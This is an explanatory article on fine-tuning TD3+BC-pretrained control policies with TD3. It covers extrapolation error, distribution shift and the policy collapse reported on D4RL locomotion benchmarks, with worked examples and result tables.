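# Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with TD3: Fine-Tuning Pretrained Policies and the Safety Risks

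## How TD3 works and how a policy is pretrained from recorded data

Offline-to-online reinforcement learning trains a controller in two stages. During offline pretraining, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without operating the machine. During online fine-tuning, the pretrained controller operates the machine, or a simulation of it, and the algorithm keeps learning from the results. Logs from human operators or older controllers often exist already, while training a controller from scratch by trial and error on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But logs seldom contain the best way to do a task, so a controller trained on them alone usually has room to improve.

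TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) is a common algorithm for the fine-tuning stage. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced it to fix problems in an older algorithm, DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). TD3 has an offline variant, TD3+BC, that adds one term to one formula. Researchers can therefore pretrain with TD3+BC, delete the term and continue with TD3, which makes the pair convenient for studying what happens when a pretrained controller starts to act.

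### The basic terms, with one robot

The cheetah, a simulated robot that runs in a vertical plane, appears in much of this literature. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version whose state *s* is a list of 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and whose action *a* is a list of 6 torques, one for each driven joint. At every time step, the controller receives the state and outputs an action. The simulator then returns the next state *s′* and a reward *r*, which in the running task increases with forward speed. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. TD3's policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action for the same state.

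Training aims at a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually 0.99. A reward 100 steps ahead then counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a cheetah that earned 5 per step forever would have a return of 500. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. Actor-critic algorithms use one neural network, the actor, as the policy, and another, the critic, to estimate Q. They improve the actor by shifting its weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate of Q for its actions.

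The critic needs something to learn from, and adding up rewards to the end of every run would be slow and noisy. It learns instead from an identity, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals the reward it brings plus γ times the value of what comes next. The algorithm takes one step of experience, computes the target

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

and moves Q(s, a) towards *y*. Such a target is bootstrapped, meaning that it rests partly on the estimate under training. This saves a great deal of data, but an error in the critic's estimate at *s′* passes into its estimate at *s*, and from there into the states before it.

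TD3 stores each step, or transition, (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. The target uses the current policy only at *s′*, so TD3 can in principle learn from data in which an earlier version of the policy, or any other controller, chose the action *a*.

### One TD3 update

TD3 trains an actor π and two critics, Q₁ and Q₂. It also keeps slowly changing copies of all three, called target networks and written π′, Q₁′ and Q₂′. With the settings that Fujimoto and colleagues used, one time step runs as follows.

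1. The robot executes a = π(s) + ε, where ε is Gaussian exploration noise with standard deviation 0.1. The transition goes into the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions (100 in the original work, 256 in most later code).
3. For each next state it computes a smoothed action, ã = π′(s′) + ε̃, where ε̃ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2, cut off at −0.5 and 0.5.
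4. It forms the target y = r + γ · min(Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã)).
5. It adjusts both critics to reduce the squared difference between their estimates Q(s, a) and *y*.
6. On every second step only, it adjusts the actor to raise Q₁(s, π(s)), and moves each target network 0.5% of the way towards its original: θ′ ← 0.005θ + 0.995θ′, where θ stands for the network's weights.

The minimum in step 4 corrects overestimation. Any critic overestimates some actions and underestimates others. The actor's update moves it towards the actions the critic rates highest, which favours those that are overestimated. So even if the errors average zero across all actions, the estimates for the actions the policy picks are too high on average, and bootstrapping spreads this error. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this for deterministic actors under mild assumptions. They also found clear overestimation in DDPG on two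 simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the policy earned in 1,000 episodes. With two critics, when one overestimates an action, the other may give a lower estimate. The minimum can be too low, but that does less harm because the actor does not move towards underestimated actions and so does not propagate the error.

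Double DQN, an older remedy for overestimation, uses the target network for a second value estimate. It helped little with an actor-critic method because the actor changes slowly, so the current critic and its lagging copy stay too similar to provide independent estimates.

The slow target networks and the delayed actor address a different fault, the build-up of error when the actor, critics and targets all change at once. On Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues varied how fast the target networks followed their originals. When the policy was frozen, the critic's estimates converged at every speed, even with no lag, but when the policy was also learning, fast target networks made the estimates diverge wildly. Poor estimates worsen the policy, which in turn worsens the estimates. Slow target networks keep the critics' training target nearly constant, and the delay gives the critics two updates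 to reduce their error before each actor update.

Smoothing the target action helps prevent the actor from exploiting narrow spikes in the critics' value estimates. A critic may assign a very high value to one exact torque and ordinary values to nearby torques, and a deterministic actor can settle on that one torque. Computing targets from slightly shifted actions trains the critics to give similar actions similar values. This noise is used only to calculate targets, whereas the exploration noise in step 1 reaches the motors, which makes it a hazard on a physical machine. Exploration noise is needed because a deterministic actor would otherwise try only one action in each state, and there would be no data on whether nearby actions work better.

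How much each technique contributes depends on the robot. Fujimoto and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time and averaged the final returns over ten runs of a million steps each. Ant is a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah is the benchmark's name for the cheetah.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No minimum of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
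| No delayed actor update | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| No target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates helps far more than TD3's other two changes on three of the four robots, but makes no difference on HalfCheetah. Delaying the policy updates and smoothing the target actions help mainly on Hopper.

### Why TD3 fails on a fixed dataset

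TD3 can learn from any transitions, but filling the replay buffer with a log and running every step except step 1 usually works badly. Suppose that in some state the log contains only torques near 0.2 for a certain joint. The critics are fitted to those torques, so their estimate at 0.9 is an extrapolation and may be far too high or too low. If it is too high, the actor's update moves the policy towards 0.9, the next targets include the inflated value, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states. In online training, the robot would try 0.9, stumble and collect a low reward, and that transition would pull the estimate down, but a fixed log never gains new transitions to correct the error.

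Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The most obvious cause is missing data, but they also identify two others. If the environment is random, a limited log gives a skewed picture of what follows an action. Training also weights each state and action by how often it occurs in the log, so the critics may be least accurate on the states and actions the current policy would visit.

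Their experiments trained DDPG on Hopper from three kinds of batch. The first came from the whole training history of a very exploratory agent, and the second held a million transitions from an expert. The third was a growing buffer on which two agents trained side by side, with only one of them acting. Both agents had identical data, but the one that did not act performed much worse in every trial. Learning from the expert's transitions also failed. The agent soon picked actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

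DDPG has a single critic, so the results of these runs may not apply to TD3. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) tested TD3 itself on fixed data without any added constraint and found it inadequate on everything except some datasets from random policies. Two critics are not enough of a safeguard here, probably because both learn from the same log. Both can overestimate the value of the same unrecorded action, and then the minimum of their estimates is also too high.

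### TD3+BC

Most offline algorithms respond by keeping the policy near the recorded actions. Fujimoto and Gu looked for the smallest change to TD3 that would do this. They left the critics' update alone and changed the actor's objective. TD3 maximises Q(s, π(s)), averaged over the batch. TD3+BC maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where *a* is the action that the log records for state *s*. The subtracted square is the behaviour-cloning penalty. Behaviour cloning means plain imitation, training a network to reproduce recorded actions, and it is what remains if λ is zero. With λ above zero, a little calculus shows the compromise. At the best action the two forces balance, so that π(s) = a + (λ/2) · ∇Q, where ∇Q is the slope of the critic's estimate at the chosen action. The policy leaves the recorded action in the direction the critic favours, by a distance proportional to how steeply the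 estimate rises.

The right λ depends on the size of Q. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared difference is at most 4 per joint, while Q may run to hundreds in one task and stay below 1 in another. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

λ = α / (average of |Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)| over the batch)

with α = 2.5. The quantity λQ then has a typical size of 2.5 whatever the scale of the rewards. The algorithm treats λ as a constant when it computes gradients. Results barely differed between α = 2 and α = 3, and began to slip on some tasks at 1, nearer to imitation, and at 4, nearer to unconstrained TD3. The authors also give a rule of thumb for new problems: lower λ if the value estimates diverge, and raise it if the policy merely matches the recorded behaviour.

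TD3+BC's only other change is to rescale each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. Removing this step reduced performance less than any other removal tested.

The TD3+BC formula is written differently across publications. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes it as a loss to minimise, which flips both signs. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) attaches α to the penalty instead of to Q, so a larger α means more imitation, the reverse of Fujimoto and Gu's convention. In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Luo, Kay and colleagues put a plus sign before the squared term inside a maximisation, which, read literally, would reward the actor for moving away from the data. This must be a typo rather than an error in the experiments, because Luo, Kay and colleagues call the term a penalty in the surrounding text, and their pretrained policies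 score about as well as Fujimoto and Gu's on the same kind of data.

### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Nearly all of these comparisons use D4RL, a benchmark that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled from fixed datasets and matching simulators. For the running and hopping robots they produced the data with SAC (soft actor-critic), an online actor-critic algorithm whose policy is random by design and earns a bonus for staying so. Three kinds of dataset recur:

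- Medium: a million transitions from one SAC policy whose training they stopped early. The quality is moderate and the variety low.
- Medium-replay: everything in the replay buffer up to the point where training reached the medium level. It includes the clumsy early attempts, so it is more varied, and it is also smaller, with about 101,000 transitions for HalfCheetah and 201,000 for Hopper in the original release.
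- Medium-expert: two million transitions, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

A dataset's behaviour policy is the policy or mixture of policies that generated it. The D4RL datasets remain in use. *Minari* (2026) describes a public library of 338 reinforcement learning datasets. It lists 31 from D4RL and gives the script that generated each one.

Raw returns differ widely between robots, so D4RL reports a normalised score:

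100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the benchmark's expert, a fully trained SAC agent for these robots, scores 100, though scores can fall outside this range. Judging from the raw and normalised results that Fu and colleagues list, the expert's return on HalfCheetah is 12,135 and the random policy's is about −280. Behaviour cloning on the medium dataset earned 4,196, a score of 36.1. SAC, trained on the same fixed data with no constraint, earned about −809, a score of −4.3. SAC reaches 100 when it can act in the environment, but here it did worse than random actions and far worse than plain imitation of the same data.

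TD3+BC does much better. Fujimoto and Gu report these averages over five runs on the second version of the datasets:

| Dataset | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48.3 | 59.3 | 83.7 |
| Medium-replay | 44.6 | 60.9 | 81.8 |
| Medium-expert | 90.7 | 98.0 | 110.1 |

The same algorithm scored 99.5 on the original release of the Hopper medium dataset, so scores from different dataset versions are not comparable. TD3+BC also performs poorly on some tasks. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, it scored 78.6 in the simplest layout but close to zero in the large ones.

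The averages also hide a weakness that matters for fine-tuning. Fujimoto and Gu looked at the worst of ten test episodes for each finished policy. Policies trained online with TD3 performed about the same in every episode, but policies from every offline algorithm they tried, including TD3+BC, did far worse in some episodes than in others. The actor is deterministic, so random action choices cannot explain the variation. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policy drifts into states the data do not cover, though they did not test this directly.

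Two other offline algorithms are often used for comparison. CQL (conservative Q-learning) builds on SAC and trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data. IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns values only from actions the dataset contains, then trains the policy to imitate the better ones. In Fujimoto and Gu's timings, a million training steps took 4 hours 11 minutes with CQL and 39 minutes with TD3+BC, which had similar or better scores on most of the datasets.

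### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues use a simple version of the two-stage procedure. They first train the actor and critics with TD3+BC for 500,000 updates on a D4RL dataset. They then fine-tune from the saved weights, dropping the behaviour-cloning penalty and keeping every other setting the same, so the actor's objective is Q(s, π(s)) again. Without the penalty, λ can be dropped too, because multiplying Q by a positive factor does not change which action is best. During fine-tuning, the agent acts in the simulator for 200,000 steps, with exploration noise for the first time, and the algorithm makes one update after each step. For comparison, they also fine-tune with the penalty kept in.

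State rescaling is easy to forget. A network trained on rescaled states needs the same means and standard deviations when it acts, so these belong with the saved weights. Luo and colleagues avoid the issue by not rescaling.

Luo and colleagues test fine-tuning with a replay buffer that starts with the whole offline dataset and with one that starts empty. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) also load both the actor and the critic and remove the penalty, but they put only part of the offline data into the buffer. They remove the penalty because their robots face disturbances during fine-tuning, and an action that worked in the recorded data may be wrong under a disturbance.

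Switching to TD3 removes the only term that kept the actor's actions close to the data, while the critics carry over unchanged, including their errors on actions missing from the log. Luo and colleagues saw performance drop sharply on several datasets as soon as fine-tuning began.

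## Distribution shift when the pretrained policy starts to act

Papers on fine-tuning still usually attribute the early drop in performance to distribution shift, the difference between the states and actions in an agent's training data and those it meets or chooses later. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026), which concerns large generalist robot policies, describes a deployed policy that reaches states and actions the training data cover poorly, where the critic's estimates are wrong and updates become unstable. But four things change when fine-tuning begins, and some probably do more harm than others.

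### Four changes at the switch

The robot meets new states because its policy differs from the behaviour policy. Small differences in torque add up over hundreds of steps, and a good pretrained policy may end up in states far from those in the log. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, where CQL can learn a passable run from the transitions of a randomly moving cheetah. A running cheetah passes through speeds and postures that random torques seldom produce.

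New actions are torques that the log does not contain for a given state, even if the state itself is familiar. Exploration noise produces some of them immediately, and the rest appear as updates change the actor.

The mix of data in the replay buffer changes too. During pretraining, every batch comes from the log. If the buffer starts with a million recorded transitions and the algorithm samples uniformly, then after 1,000 steps of acting, only about one in four batches of 256 contains a new transition. If the buffer starts empty, every batch consists entirely of new transitions.

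Finally, the training objective changes, because TD3 drops the behaviour-cloning penalty.

New states alone cannot explain a fall below the offline score, because that score comes from running the pretrained policy in the simulator and already includes the effect of any unfamiliar states the policy reaches. If a cheetah scores 48 after pretraining, its performance falls only when updates change the actor, apart from chance and exploration noise.

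### Evaluation mismatch and improvement mismatch

*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie et al., 2024) divides the change of objective into two parts. One is evaluation mismatch, which means that the critic was trained by a different rule offline than online. The paper's main example is CQL, where the value estimates jump when SAC takes over and stops pushing down the values of actions outside the data. IQL has an evaluation mismatch for a different reason, which is that its critic does not estimate the value of the policy that will act.

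An improvement mismatch arises because the actor's objective combines the critic's estimate with closeness to the data during offline training, but uses only the estimate online. The pretrained policy's action is therefore often not the one with the highest estimate, and the first updates move the policy away from behaviour that worked.

The switch from TD3+BC to TD3 is mainly an improvement mismatch, because the critics' update rule stays the same. Rearranging the formula for the TD3+BC actor gives λ∇Q = 2(π(s) − a), so the critic's slope is zero only where the policy exactly matches the recorded action. Everywhere else, the behavior-cloning penalty was offsetting a slope that remains when the penalty is removed. The further the pretrained policy departed from the data to improve on it, the more strongly the first updates push the policy.

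### A worked example

Suppose a robot chooses one torque *a* between −1 and 1, after which the episode ends. The true value is 1 − a², so the best torque is 0, with a value of 1. The log contains only torques near 0, and the critic has learned the straight line 1 + 0.5a. The critic fits the log very well, with an error of at most 0.06 between −0.1 and 0.1, but its error at a = 1 is 1.5.

If the recorded action is 0, TD3+BC maximises λ(1 + 0.5a) − a². The slope of this expression, 0.5λ − 2a, is zero at a = 0.25λ. Without the penalty, the slope is 0.5 everywhere, and the actor keeps increasing a until it reaches the motor's limit.

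| Actor's objective | Action | Critic's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (λ = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With penalty, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| With penalty, λ = 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1.50 | 0 |

The average value in this log is about 1, so λ = 2.5 corresponds to the default α of Fujimoto and Gu. The penalty limits how much the critic's error affects the robot's actions, but it does not correct the critic.

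In a longer task, the error also spreads to earlier steps. The robot might first have to choose between turning left, which ends the episode with a reward of 1.2, and turning right, which earns nothing yet and leads to the torque choice above. With γ = 0.99, turning right is worth at most 0.99. Under the λ = 1 policy, the critic's target for turning right is 0.99 × 1.13, or about 1.11, and the robot correctly turns left. Without the penalty, the target is 0.99 × 1.5, or about 1.49, so the actor turns right and takes the robot to the state where the critic is most wrong.

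A collapse results from a feedback loop. When the critic overestimates an action's value, the actor shifts toward that action. The new actions lead to new states, where the critic must also extrapolate, and bootstrapping carries its errors into the targets for earlier states. With γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks an overestimate by only 1% for each step it propagates back.

### Why a second critic may not help

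TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which protects against errors that the critics don't share. If the second critic in the example had learned 1 − 0.5a, the lower estimate at a = 1 would be 0.5, the target for turning right would be about 0.5, and the robot would turn left. But if the second critic had learned 1 + 0.4a, the lower estimate would be 1.4, the target would be about 1.39, and the robot would still turn right. The second case is quite likely after offline pretraining because both critics learned from the same log.

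Taking the minimum of the two critics may also fail to help even when they disagree, because TD3 uses the minimum only in the critics' targets and trains the actor on the first critic alone. In the torque example, the episode ends after the choice, so the target is just the reward, and a second critic with lower estimates changes nothing. The actor still follows the first critic's estimate, 1 + 0.5a, up to the torque limit.

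### How acting corrects the critic

Once the robot acts, new data can correct the critic's overestimate. When the robot tries a = 1 and receives 0, the result contradicts the critic's estimate of 1.5.

How much one such point helps depends on how the critic generalises. If the critic keeps its value and slope at 0 and bends to pass through the new point, its estimate becomes 1 + 0.5a − 1.5a². This peaks at a = 0.17, where the robot earns 0.97, more than it earned with the penalised policy. If the critic can only represent straight lines, the line through both points is 1 − a. The actor then moves to the opposite limit, a = −1, where the estimate is 2, and the robot earns 0 a second time before the critic learns that this side is bad too. A neural network is more flexible than a line, but correcting an error in one place can still create another elsewhere.

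In either case the robot has to take a bad action before the critic can learn that it is bad, though not necessarily the worst action. The actor moves gradually, and at a = 0.5 the robot would already earn 0.75 where the critic predicted 1.25. If the critic learned from that quickly enough, the actor would turn back before reaching the limit. How far performance drops therefore depends on how quickly the critic corrects its predictions compared with how quickly the actor moves, and a buffer full of old transitions slows the correction.

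### Errors in real pretrained critics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measured how wrong pretrained critics are at the switch from offline to online training. They ran each pretrained policy with noise, compared the critic's estimates with the returns that followed, and subtracted the relative error of a SAC agent trained online. Critics from TD3+BC and CQL usually overestimated, even though CQL's training is meant to prevent overestimation. Critics from EDAC, an offline algorithm with a large ensemble of critics, underestimated severely.

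The actor is affected less by the size of the critic's error than by how the error varies across actions. A critic that overestimates every action by 100 has the same slope as a perfect one, so it moves the actor in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the critics ranked state-action pairs correctly, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. All three offline algorithms ranked pairs less accurately than online SAC at comparable performance. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because the actor depends on the ranking of actions within one state, while the pairs came from short windows within an episode and so mostly involved different states.

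### Lee and colleagues' experiments with CQL and SAC

Much of the current thinking about the switch from offline to online training goes back to Lee and colleagues, who pretrained with CQL and fine-tuned with SAC. To measure the shift, they trained a variational autoencoder on state-action pairs from the random HalfCheetah dataset. This kind of network learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and can estimate how likely a new input is under its training data. They then compared held-out pairs from the dataset with pairs that a CQL agent collected after pretraining on it, and found that the likelihoods of the two groups clearly differed.

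They then varied the samples used for fine-tuning on the medium HalfCheetah dataset. When SAC trained on online samples alone, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000, or from roughly 38 to 26 on the normalised scale. When it sampled uniformly from old and new transitions together, performance stayed stable at first but improved slowly, because few batches contained much new data.

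Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of the critic alone. They paired one pretrained CQL actor with either its own pessimistic critic or a neutral critic, which they trained from scratch on the same logged data to evaluate that actor without pessimism. On the random dataset, both versions fine-tuned about equally well. On medium-expert, the version with the neutral critic lost its good initial policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point.

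Lee and colleagues also used the random dataset to demonstrate the shift in states and actions, but the neutral critic did little damage there. They attribute this to the dataset's wide coverage of actions. A critic trained on the results of many bad torques is less likely to make a large error than one trained only on competent running. New data that look very different from the logged data are therefore not a reliable sign of danger.

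Lee and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Balanced replay chooses which transitions to train on. A small network estimates the density ratio

w(s, a) = d_on(s, a) / d_off(s, a)

where d_on and d_off are the frequencies of a state-action pair in the online and offline data. It learns the ratio from batches of both kinds, without estimating either frequency separately. The algorithm then draws transitions with probability proportional to w, so an old transition that resembles the policy's current behaviour comes up often and an irrelevant one rarely. To prevent a few transitions from dominating, Lee and colleagues take the fifth root of the ratio in the locomotion tasks, which turns a ratio of 32 into 2, and then rescale the results.

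New transitions start with a high priority, chosen so that the first 1,000 online samples make up 50% or 75% of the draws. With a million recorded transitions and the 50% setting, each new transition is initially 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as an old one. After a new transition is first used, its priority follows the estimated ratio. On random datasets, the algorithm soon stopped using the old transitions, but it kept using them on medium-expert, which contains useful expert behaviour.

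The second part, a pessimistic ensemble, combines five separately pretrained CQL agents by averaging their critics and merging their policies. Each critic is already pessimistic, so an average is enough, whereas TD3 needs the minimum of its critics. If one critic mistakenly gives an unseen action a high value, averaging it with the other four reduces the error. Larger ensembles did better, at up to five times the computation. Neither part was enough alone. Even with the ensemble, training on online samples only or on uniform samples was still slow and unstable. The combination also didn't prevent every early drop in performance. In simulated tasks where a robot arm worked from camera images, the agents needed about 200 episodes to get back to their initial score.

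### Which of these findings hold for TD3

*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to look for a shift in states and actions on Walker2d when TD3-based fine-tuning follows TD3+BC. With the random dataset, the policy's behaviour differed from the data from the start. With medium and medium-replay, the two overlapped at first and separated later. Yet Luo, Kay and colleagues saw TD3's performance drop immediately on medium datasets. If the states and actions still resembled the dataset at that point, the changed objective is the more likely cause of the drop, although a t-SNE plot can hide small differences that matter to a critic.

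Luo, Kay and colleagues also ran a TD3 version of the experiment on samples. On medium datasets, TD3 collapsed when it trained on online data alone, as SAC had. It also collapsed when the buffer started with the offline data, so it lacked the early stability that Lee and colleagues found with uniform sampling. This is probably because training TD3 on a buffer of mostly old transitions amounts to running it offline, which overestimates values. SAC had the benefit of starting with a pessimistic critic. Keeping the share of offline samples in each batch constant did not prevent the collapse either, and Luo, Kay and colleagues conclude that changing the sampling strategy is unlikely to be enough.

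Their runs, however, used fixed shares rather than the learned weights of balanced replay. Shin and colleagues combine balanced replay with TD3 and an additional critic, so their main results do not show what the replay contributes. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lee and Park, 2025) proposes a newer scheme that weights each recorded run by how probable its actions are under the current policy, which requires no extra network. They tested it with three algorithms other than TD3. TD3 would need a modification first, because a deterministic policy does not assign probabilities to actions it would not take.

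Luo, Xie and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to the experiment on critics. They retrained a critic to evaluate the offline policy without pessimism, much as Lee and colleagues had done, and then let TD3 update the actor with it. Performance fell sharply at the start and did not recover, whether the critic kept learning or was frozen. Because a frozen critic cannot accumulate bootstrapped errors during fine-tuning, a collapse does not require the full feedback loop. Training the actor to maximize the value estimates of a fixed, slightly wrong critic can be enough to ruin a good policy.

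## Policy collapse at the start of fine-tuning

Policy collapse is a severe fall in performance soon after online fine-tuning begins. Luo, Kay and colleagues studied it with TD3 and describe a sudden drop when the pretrained agent starts to learn from its own actions. They set no threshold for how deep or long the drop must be, so deciding whether a dip counts as collapse takes some judgement. Other problems can also worsen a learning curve, and they need different remedies.

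Ordinary fluctuation is the easiest to distinguish from policy collapse. An agent in normal TD3 training may lose ten points between two evaluations and regain them by the next. These dips come at different times in different runs, so averaging over several seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices) mostly removes them. A collapse remains visible in the average because many runs fall at the same point.

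In slow improvement, the agent's score stays near its offline level and barely rises. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time on one dataset becomes worse at learning from new data. A sign of this would be a freshly initialised network overtaking the pretrained one. Luo and colleagues saw the opposite. TD3 agents without pretraining did worse than pretrained ones over the same number of online steps, so the benefit of pretraining outweighed any loss of plasticity.

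### Forgetting of rarely visited states

Forgetting can look like a policy collapse. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) studied agents that lose one skill while practising another. An agent constantly visits the states near the start of a task, but it reaches later states only if it handles the early ones well. The same network weights control its behaviour in both, so updates on the early states also change its behaviour in the later ones, where it collects no new data to correct the damage.

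In one test, Wołczyk and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall and push an object around a wall, in one episode. The pretrained policy could do the last two tasks but not the first two. During fine-tuning with SAC, the policy lost its ability to do the later tasks while it was learning the earlier ones. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing an object around the wall was zero. It relearned slowly, and fine-tuning worked no better than training from scratch. When they added a term that kept the policy close to its pretrained behaviour on stored states, the arm completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

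The arm's overall score could not fall, because the arm couldn't get past the first task at the outset. In the dungeon game NetHack, a policy that imitated a rule-based program scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Plain fine-tuning did lower this policy's score, and the agent never recovered. Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy on the states the agent visited raised the score to about 10,000. Because the learning curve alone could not show which skills the agent had lost, Wołczyk and colleagues tested for forgetting directly by starting episodes on deeper levels, at the points where the rule-based program had first entered them.

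None of these experiments used TD3, but they suggest a way to test whether forgetting causes its collapse. If it does, keeping the offline data in the replay buffer should help, as keeping old examples helped the robot arm.

### TD3 and TD3+BC on eight datasets

Luo and colleagues compared both algorithms and both ways of starting the replay buffer on the medium and medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over ten seeds, after the 500,000 offline updates and after the 200,000 online steps.

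| Dataset | TD3, offline data kept | TD3+BC, offline data kept | TD3, empty buffer | TD3+BC, empty buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 47.0 → 69.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 | 46.8 → 82.5 | 47.0 → 62.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 43.8 → 70.1 | 43.7 → 48.7 | 43.8 → 81.0 | 43.8 → 62.4 |
| Hopper medium | 55.0 → 88.6 | 55.5 → 58.4 | 55.1 → 90.9 | 54.4 → 98.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 46.2 → 103.1 | 51.4 → 87.7 | 44.8 → 94.5 | 49.2 → 102.8 |
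| Walker2d medium | 80.9 → 82.1 | 80.7 → 84.6 | 80.2 → 85.2 | 82.3 → 97.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 72.6 → 100.1 | 79.1 → 90.3 | 72.7 → 98.9 | 73.6 → 104.2 |
| Ant medium | 113.5 → 123.3 | 111.4 → 120.9 | 112.3 → 104.7 | 113.0 → 133.0 |
| Ant medium-replay | 78.3 → 127.6 | 85.0 → 126.7 | 78.6 → 122.9 | 76.6 → 132.3 |

With the offline data kept in the replay buffer, TD3 gained 22.7 points on HalfCheetah medium and TD3+BC gained 1.8. Recorded actions from a mediocre policy still made up at least four-fifths of the buffer at the end, so the behaviour-cloning penalty kept pulling the TD3+BC actor towards them. But TD3 collapsed early on the medium datasets, while TD3+BC didn't collapse on any of the eight datasets.

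When fine-tuning started with an empty buffer instead, TD3+BC remained stable, improved much faster, and finished ahead of TD3 on six of the eight datasets. The penalty now compared the actor's actions with those the agent had recently taken, so the actions it pulled the actor towards changed as the policy improved. The exception was HalfCheetah, where keeping the penalty lowered the score by almost 20 points.

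These runs are evidence against forgetting as the main cause of the collapse, because TD3 collapsed on the medium datasets with or without the offline data. In the frozen-critic experiment of Luo, Xie and colleagues, performance also fell, even though a frozen critic cannot forget anything. Forgetting may explain the collapse on Walker2d medium-replay, where TD3 collapsed only when the buffer started empty. The actor may have lost old skills, or the critic may have lost its record of which actions ended badly.

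Later work shows that keeping the imitation penalty is not always safe. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studies expressive policies, which can represent complicated distributions over actions, and links their collapse to continued imitation on online data alone. The same arrangement kept TD3+BC stable for Luo and colleagues. The paper also rules out the explanation that the Adam optimiser's running averages of past gradients, left over from pretraining, misdirect the first online updates. Resetting these averages fixed none of the six failing cases.

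When TD3 is used for fine-tuning, the effect of adding a behaviour-cloning penalty depends on how the agent was pretrained. *SMAC* (2026) fine-tuned agents from several offline algorithms with both TD3 and TD3+BC, which includes the penalty. In some environments, the penalty stabilised agents pretrained with IQL and TD3+BC, which constrain the policy offline. Agents pretrained with CQL or with SMAC, the paper's own algorithm, suffered long-term performance losses with the penalty but not with plain TD3. SMAC's agents made a smooth transition in all six environments with TD3 but in only four with TD3+BC. The paper proposes that stability depends on whether training can move from the offline solution to a better online one without passing through bad policies.

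### Why less diverse data made the collapse worse

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the collapse was more visible on medium datasets than on medium-replay datasets, and TD3 had more difficulty recovering on the medium ones. Action coverage is a more likely explanation than starting performance, which was similar at least on HalfCheetah (47.0 for medium and 43.8 for medium-replay). Medium-replay data contain many more bad actions from which the critics can learn. Lee and colleagues also credited action coverage for the mild results on their random dataset.

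But the datasets also differ in size, and Luo and colleagues did not vary diversity separately. They used the second version of the datasets, in which HalfCheetah medium-replay has about 202,000 transitions and medium has a million. After 10,000 online steps, new transitions make up about 5% of a buffer that started with medium-replay data and 1% of one that started with medium data. New transitions therefore correct the critics sooner in the smaller buffer. Buffer size can't be the whole explanation, because medium-replay agents were also more stable when the buffer started empty, except on Walker2d.

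Fixing the proportion of offline and online samples in each batch removes this effect of the offline dataset's size, yet TD3 still collapsed. Luo and colleagues concluded that only an inaccurate critic could explain the collapse. The early online transitions come from a policy close to the pretrained one, so they contain little information about the actions an inaccurate critic is about to push the actor toward, and sampling them more often doesn't add any. Their remedy, TD3-C, therefore limits changes to the policy without changing the sampling.

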